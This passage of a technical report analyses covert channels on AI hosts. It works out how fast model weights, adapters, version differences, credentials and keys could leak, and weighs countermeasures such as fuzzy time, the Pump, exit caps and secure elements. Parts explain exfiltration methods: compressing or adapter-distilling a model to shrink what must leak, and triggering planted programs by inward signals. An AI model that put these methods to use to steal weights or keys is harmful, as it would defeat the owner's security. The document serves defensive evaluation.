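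Morris and colleagues tested only maths. They suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Training on example answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than training on rewards. But larger models needed smaller updates, and the researchers expect that a handful of parameters may be enough to adapt trillion-parameter models to many tasks.

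An adapter does nothing without its base model, so stealing only the adapter is worthwhile only if the thief can get the base another way. The company may have built on a model that anyone can download, or the thief may have stolen the base earlier. The adapter also has to contain something the thief could not cheaply reproduce. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9, so that adapter would not be worth stealing. An adapter trained on confidential records or years of expert feedback is a better target. It probably has to store more information, so it is likely to be closer to millions of bits than to 208.

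### Differences between versions

A thief who already has one version of a model may need to steal only the changes to get the next. These changes can be much smaller than the model if the company trained the old version further, but they are about as large as the model if it trained the new version from scratch.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested four pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version improved by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a rank-32 adapter on 100 problems to imitate the improved version. With 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the base, the adapter matched the improved version's accuracy on two maths tests. These tests cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the adapter captures the entire change, because they don't cover everything else the model does.

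If the difference took up 0.5% of the 500-gigabyte file, the break-even rate for two years would fall from 63,400 to about 317 bits per second. The share may be lower for a large model, because doubling the width of a matrix doubles the size of an adapter of fixed rank but quadruples the size of the matrix.

The thief has to produce this small file before sending it. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a file as large as the model, unless the difference compresses well. Training an adapter to imitate the new version takes time on the accelerators, which the owner might notice. Even so, if a base model has already leaked, the size of the full weights may not protect later versions built on it.

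### Login credentials

Passwords, access tokens and the private keys that identify servers and administrators are about as small as encryption keys. A random 12-character password that draws on the 95 characters of a standard keyboard has 95^12 possibilities, or about 79 bits. Passwords that people make up usually have fewer bits.

The value of a credential depends on what it gives access to. A thief who leaks an administrator's login through a channel of one bit per second might then use it to copy the weights over the ordinary network at a billion bits per second. An egress limit still holds, provided that nobody can use the stolen login to change the limit.

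The owner of a system can cancel a credential that opens it, or set the credential to expire, but cannot do the same with the key to a stolen disk. A 256-bit token that expires after an hour cannot leak in full before then through a channel slower than 0.07 bits per second. For a token that expires after 15 minutes, the threshold is 0.28 bits per second. At 0.1 bits per second, a six-digit login code takes 200 seconds to leak, so a code that is valid for 30 seconds will expire first. Short lifetimes do not help if the same partition also holds a permanent credential for requesting new tokens.

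Gligor's suggested limit of 0.002 bits per second for eight-hour session keys also assumes that the key becomes useless when the session ends. But if the thief has recorded the encrypted traffic, the key stays valuable after that, and the owner needs a much stricter limit.

### Algorithmic insights

AI companies also want to protect the techniques and design know-how that make their models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls these algorithmic insights. This RAND report extends the 2024 work on model weights that introduced Security Level 5. It finds no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal, and so no natural "size defense". Insights range from a few sentences to whole training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. Attention, the mechanism behind modern language models, is simple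 enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

A 300-character description of such an idea would take 40 minutes to send over a channel of 1 bit per second. A system of 30,000 lines would take 111 days, or perhaps a few weeks if the thief compressed it first. Neither delay is long enough to rely on for protection, though some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover the same thing or something better.

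Stolen weights work immediately, but a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. To them, it may be worth more than any single model, because it can improve several generations of models. The risk therefore comes mainly from rival companies and states, which could steal the insight themselves or buy it from a thief who can't use it.

Covert channels are probably a minor route for stealing most insights. An idea that hundreds of employees know is more likely to leak through one of those employees than through a processor's cache. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal an insight. The experts rated routes that depend on people, such as careless conversations and conference talks, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

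Covert channel analysis is more useful for details that are stored in files and known to few people, such as a complete training recipe. A host that only runs the finished model does not need the recipe, so the owner can leave it off that machine. Where several secret projects share computers, the RAND framework recommends separating the projects into compartments. At the fourth of its five levels, the kernel enforces the boundaries and the compartments share as few resources as possible. Limiting shared resources also removes many of the covert channels between compartments.

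### Commands sent inward

Covert channels can also carry information into a partition that the policy closes to outsiders. Gligor gives the example of a program that prints a company's cheques. Only trusted users may give it instructions, but it contains a Trojan horse. A less trusted user signals to the Trojan horse through a covert channel to influence which cheques the program prints. The Trojan horse is the receiver, so the attack does not require any secret to leave the program.

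On an AI host, a hostile program in the weights partition might wait for a signal before it starts leaking data or tampering with the model's answers. A four-bit signal is enough to choose among 16 prepared actions. Sending it takes 40 seconds at 0.1 bits per second, and 23 days at the strict limit suggested for keys, one bit every 5.7 days. Slowing the channel therefore does little to stop the signal. An egress limit does not help either, because it restricts only outgoing data.

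Closing every covert channel into the partition might not stop the attack. In the example machine, the weights partition reads users' questions, and an attacker can put a command in a question. A hostile program could also start on a date chosen in advance. Inward channels matter most on machines that take no outside requests, such as those in a weight enclave, but even an air-gapped network has to take in training data. Thiergart and colleagues require automated screening and human review of all outside data, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting hostile content is an open research problem.

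One-way links can also let signals in. A sender usually wants confirmation that a message has arrived, and the receiver can signal back by varying when it confirms. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll database in which less secret software triggers a secret pay calculation and then resets each employee's weekly hours. Removing the confirmation closes the channel, but the software can then no longer detect whether the calculation has started, and it may erase the hours before they are used. A link that carries results out of a weight enclave has the same problem. Someone outside can send a command in by timing the confirmations, but without them the enclave cannot detect which results were lost.

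## How should the channels that remain be limited on an AI host?

An owner can remove a covert channel, slow it down or record its use. Slowing the channels can be enough to protect the 500-gigabyte model, but a 256-bit key can leak through almost any channel that still works. The owner therefore has to set a separate limit for each secret on the host, and keep keys in hardware that shares nothing with untrusted software.

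### Removing what the partitions share

To remove a channel, Gligor suggests giving each partition a fixed share of the resource, or removing the feature that reveals one partition's activity to another. Developers can give each classification its own set of names for the objects Unix programs use to exchange messages, with little loss of speed. Fixed shares of memory are less efficient, because some of them sit idle. Some features have to stay because too many programs rely on them, such as the Unix rule behind the directory channel, that nobody can delete a directory with files in it.

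Fixed shares of processor time are also wasteful. According to the engineer writing on Multicians, closing a channel that works through processor demand means reserving time for the more secret programs and leaving the processor idle when they do not need it.

A memory bus is harder to divide, but programs can take turns using it. Gligor describes a mode in which several processors run at once only if their programs have the same classification. If no waiting program shares the running program's classification, all the other processors stand idle. Administrators can reduce this idle time by switching the mode on only when they need it. On the example machine, the owner could stop the model for one minute a day while the diagnostic tool runs, which would take up about 0.07% of the serving time. The kernel would still need time protection to clear the traces left in the caches.

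If the tool does not need direct access to the server's hardware, the owner can move it to its own small computer. This removes the channels through shared caches and buses and is probably cheaper than leaving accelerators idle.

### Delays and random numbers

Gligor recommends delays mainly for resource-exhaustion channels, such as the full connection table, where the kernel can delay only the error message. Administrators should be able to adjust the delay, so they can measure its effect on performance and lengthen it when they move to faster hardware.

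Deciding where in the kernel to put the delay can be hard. In Unix, the call that creates a file returns the same error whether the table of open files or the table of file records is full. Code near the top of the kernel may be unable to distinguish the two cases, and so unable to give each channel the shortest delay that would work. A delay in the routine that manages a table covers every call that uses the routine, but it has to be long enough for the fastest of those calls, so it slows the others more than necessary.

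For event-count channels, such as the running connection number, the kernel can hand out numbers in random order instead of adding delays, which would make every legitimate request wait. Gligor estimates that a similar channel, which uses Unix process numbers, carries 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Random numbering can make it negligible with almost no overhead, provided there are enough numbers to choose from.

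The defender can also add noise by running extra programs that disturb the channel. These programs slow the whole system, and even a 75% cut in capacity only makes a patient sender take four times as long, so a key that would have leaked in about 4 minutes leaks in about 17.

### Fuzzy time

Delays in kernel calls do not affect channels through caches and buses, but their receivers need a clock. Hu, of Digital Equipment Corporation, developed fuzzy time, a set of techniques that adds noise to every clock a program can read. It ran in the VAX security kernel, which the company designed to meet the A1 requirements.

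Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, examines how noise affects a bus channel that could carry more than 1,000 bits per second. The kernel holds back all events that a program could use as a clock, such as timer signals and completed disk reads, and delivers them at random intervals that average 20 milliseconds. The receiver then gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. To regain the original speed, the receiver would have to get 20 bits from each reading by distinguishing about a million levels of bus traffic.

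Hu reported that fuzzy time reduced the channel to less than ten bits per second. The developers told Gray that this was the speed of their own test program, so it is only a lower bound on the channel's capacity. Gray could not calculate the capacity because a sender has 2^100 possible signals in a tenth of a second. Trostle (1993) modelled a system with fuzzy time and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second.

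Fuzzy time used 5 to 6% of processor time in benchmarks, but Gray notes that the developers did not report its effect on response times. Each request to a device and each reply must wait for the next tick. These delays would probably slow an AI host more than they slowed the VAX, because the host's processor constantly exchanges work with the accelerators. The owner could blur only the diagnostic tool's clocks, since the tool is the receiver. But the tool must then run on a single core, because a second core could serve as a clock.

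Gray proposed an alternative whose capacity is easy to calculate. Every 10 milliseconds, the hardware randomly selects either normal operation or a mode in which each processor has a fixed time slot on the bus. If a receiver can distinguish 100 levels of traffic, normal operation carries 100 × log2 100 = 664 bits per second. Using fixed slots 90% of the time reduces this to about 66, and using them all the time reduces it to zero. Fixed slots can waste bandwidth, because each of n processors gets at most 1/n of the bus even when the others are idle. The method also needs special hardware and affects only the bus.

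The table shows how long a thief would need at each of these rates. The rates come from early 1990s hardware, and a modern bus would probably carry more.

| Countermeasure | Bits per second | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak the model from one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 127 years |
| Fixed slots 90% of the time | 66 | 4 seconds | 1,900 years |
| Fuzzy time, Trostle's model | 50 | 5 seconds | 2,500 years |
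| Fuzzy time, Hu's test | 10 | 26 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Fixed slots all the time | 0 | never | never |

### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a device called the Pump for one-way links. The receiver on such a link can signal back to the sender by varying when it acknowledges messages, and the Pump limits this. It puts each message in a buffer and acknowledges it as soon as there is room, without waiting for the receiver to collect it. The sender can therefore safely delete its own copy, provided the buffer is in storage that survives a crash.

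While the buffer has room, the receiver cannot influence the acknowledgements. But a hostile receiver can stop collecting messages until the buffer is full, and each acknowledgement must then wait until the receiver frees a space. If the receiver chooses between waits of 10 and 20 milliseconds, it creates the channel of 69.4 bits per second worked out earlier. Using longer waits as additional signals raises the capacity towards 100 bits per second.

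The Pump lowers this capacity by adding random delays to the acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz designed it to have almost no effect on performance when no hostile program is present. But the Pump doesn't close the channel, so a short message can still get through. It also becomes part of the trusted computing base, because a faulty Pump could pass on more than acknowledgements.

On the example machine, the Pump would suit the diagnostic tool's reports to the network partition, since nothing should flow back to the tool. It would also suit the delivery of training data to a weight enclave. It would not stop a thief from hiding data in the model's answers, which travel in a permitted direction.

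### Why audit works poorly for timing channels

Auditing leaves the channel open but is meant to deter its use. Gligor says that for this to work, the log must identify the sender and receiver, be impossible for users to bypass, and avoid false alarms. These conditions are hard to meet even for storage channels, because legitimate programs use the same kernel calls. If the diagnostic tool opens a connection, the log does not show whether it did so to use the connection or to check for free slots. Two programs can also spread a message over several channels so that the activity on each one looks like noise.

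An auditor who detects a channel can estimate how much data has leaked, but usually can't tell what the data was, because the sender can encrypt it first.

Timing channels through hardware are harder still to audit. The sender and receiver may do nothing except read their own memory, which creates no event for the kernel to log. Recording every memory access would slow the machine far too much. The processor's counters measure memory activity roughly, but they can miss channels such as the one through compressed caches.

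Auditing is more useful against a long theft than a short one. If the model takes weeks to leak, an auditor has time to notice and respond, but a key can leak within minutes, probably before anyone reads the log.

### A limit for each secret

Rearranging the leak-time formula gives the highest rate the owner can allow for a secret:

limit = required bits / useful life.

The table uses a useful life of two years for every secret. The last column divides the total evenly among 10,000 hosts that all hold the secret.

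| Secret | Required bits | Total limit (bits per second) | Limit per host (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, uncompressed | 4 × 10^12 | 63,400 | 6.3 |
| Model, compressed 16 times | 2.5 × 10^11 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Model, compressed 100 times | 4 × 10^10 | 634 | 0.06 |
| Version difference, 0.5% of the file | 2 × 10^10 | 317 | 0.03 |
| Adapter with 4.2 million parameters | 6.7 × 10^7 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
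| 256-bit key | 256 | one bit every 2.85 days | one bit every 78 years |

If a thief can compress the model by a factor of 100, the limit per host is below the old audit threshold and too low to confirm with the methods used on seL4. Those tests used a threshold of a thousandth of a bit per use, which at 500 uses a second is 0.5 bits per second, about eight times the limit.

Under time protection, 0.3 bits per second still leaked through seL4's kernel code, which would add up to 3,000 bits per second across 10,000 hosts. At that rate, the uncompressed model would take 42 years to leak, but 16-fold compression would cut this to 2.6 years and 100-fold compression to 154 days. An owner with a large fleet therefore cannot rely on time protection alone unless tests show that the model stops working when compressed that heavily.

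The limits in the table are break-even rates. The owner needs a safety margin below them, because measurements may underestimate a channel's capacity and the secret may stay valuable for longer than expected. With a tenfold margin, the limit for the model compressed 100-fold is 63 bits per second in total, or one bit from each host every 2.6 minutes. The margin does not need to allow for compression if the owner has already assumed the worst plausible case.

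A delay long enough to meet these limits may be unusable. In the earlier channel, the quick signal lasts 10 milliseconds. If the kernel delays only the other signal, the error message, the delay has to be almost three minutes to reduce the capacity to 0.06 bits per second. That might be acceptable for legitimate programs if the error is rare. The delay has to be about 72 days to stop a 256-bit key from leaking within two years.

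An owner who stays well within the limit for the weights can reasonably argue for running untrusted software in their partition, unless the partition also holds a key.

### Keeping keys in separate hardware

Thiergart and colleagues require each accelerator in a weight enclave to keep its keys in a dedicated secure element, a protected component that the host computer cannot access. Data reach the accelerator encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts them. Before decrypting anything, it must block the host from the memory involved. It must then encrypt the results before restoring the host's access.

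If this works, a hostile program on the host has neither the key nor a readable copy of the weights. It might still be able to combine permitted operations, each harmless by itself, into a sequence that copies the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware could accept only approved sequences, or that the owner could restrict the accelerator to larger blocks of code that developers have checked for leaks.

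Current accelerators fall short of this design. According to the draft, they have no protection against such combinations, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable hardware will be available in time. Until then, an owner can at least keep long-lived keys in a separate security chip and make sure no copy remains in the host's memory.

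A secure element stops a program from copying a key, but a program with permission to use the key can still request decryptions. The owner therefore has to restrict what the element will decrypt and for which programs. The element's response time must not depend on the key, or an attacker could learn the key from the timing. Under NSA guidance, a covert channel analysis should cover any data that can affect the cryptography.

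### Kernel channels or the exit cap

For protecting the weights, an exit cap usually deserves more effort than the kernel's covert channels. It covers channels that no analyst has found, and it still applies after the owner updates a driver or replaces a processor. Either change can invalidate a kernel analysis.

A thief who controls the weights partition has little reason to use a slow covert channel if the model's answers already leave by an approved route. Covert channels become more attractive once the owner limits and checks those answers. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day should therefore reduce and check that traffic before it spends heavily on closing a channel of 100 bits per second.

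An exit cap does not protect small secrets, though. At a limit of 634 bits per second, a 256-bit key can still leak in less than half a second. Kernel work is therefore most valuable around the partitions that hold keys and other short secrets, once the owner has moved as many of these as possible off the host.

A separation kernel could also be useful in the device that controls the exit, which needs far less software than an AI server. The NSA describes a similar design for passing data between classifications, with a filter on each side and a guard in the middle, each in its own partition. An attacker would have to defeat all of them. The NSA says this can make up for less rigorous evaluation of each part, as long as the parts do not share a flaw.

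### What an evaluator should ask to see

An evaluator who has to judge an AI host should ask the owner for:

- A list of every secret on the host, with its required bits, useful life and resulting limit. It should include keys, credentials and adapters as well as the weights.
- An inventory of the hardware that partitions share, including accelerators and the links between them, with the analysis that covers each item.
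- The estimated capacity and measured rate of each channel, together with the processor, clocks, memory and software versions used. Another team should be able to repeat the measurements.
- Test results with each countermeasure switched on, and a record of who can change its settings.
- The total rate for the whole fleet, including copies of the model at other sites.
- The results of compressing the owner's own model and retraining it, since this determines how low the limit has to be.
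- Proof that untrusted software cannot read the keys, and a list of the programs that can ask the secure element to use them.
- Tests in which staff try to send more data through the exit than the cap allows, and an account of every route that bypasses it, such as disks and backups.
- A list of the channels that the audit log cannot detect, and the usual time before someone reads the log.
- The changes that trigger a new analysis, such as a firmware update, a new accelerator or a larger fleet.
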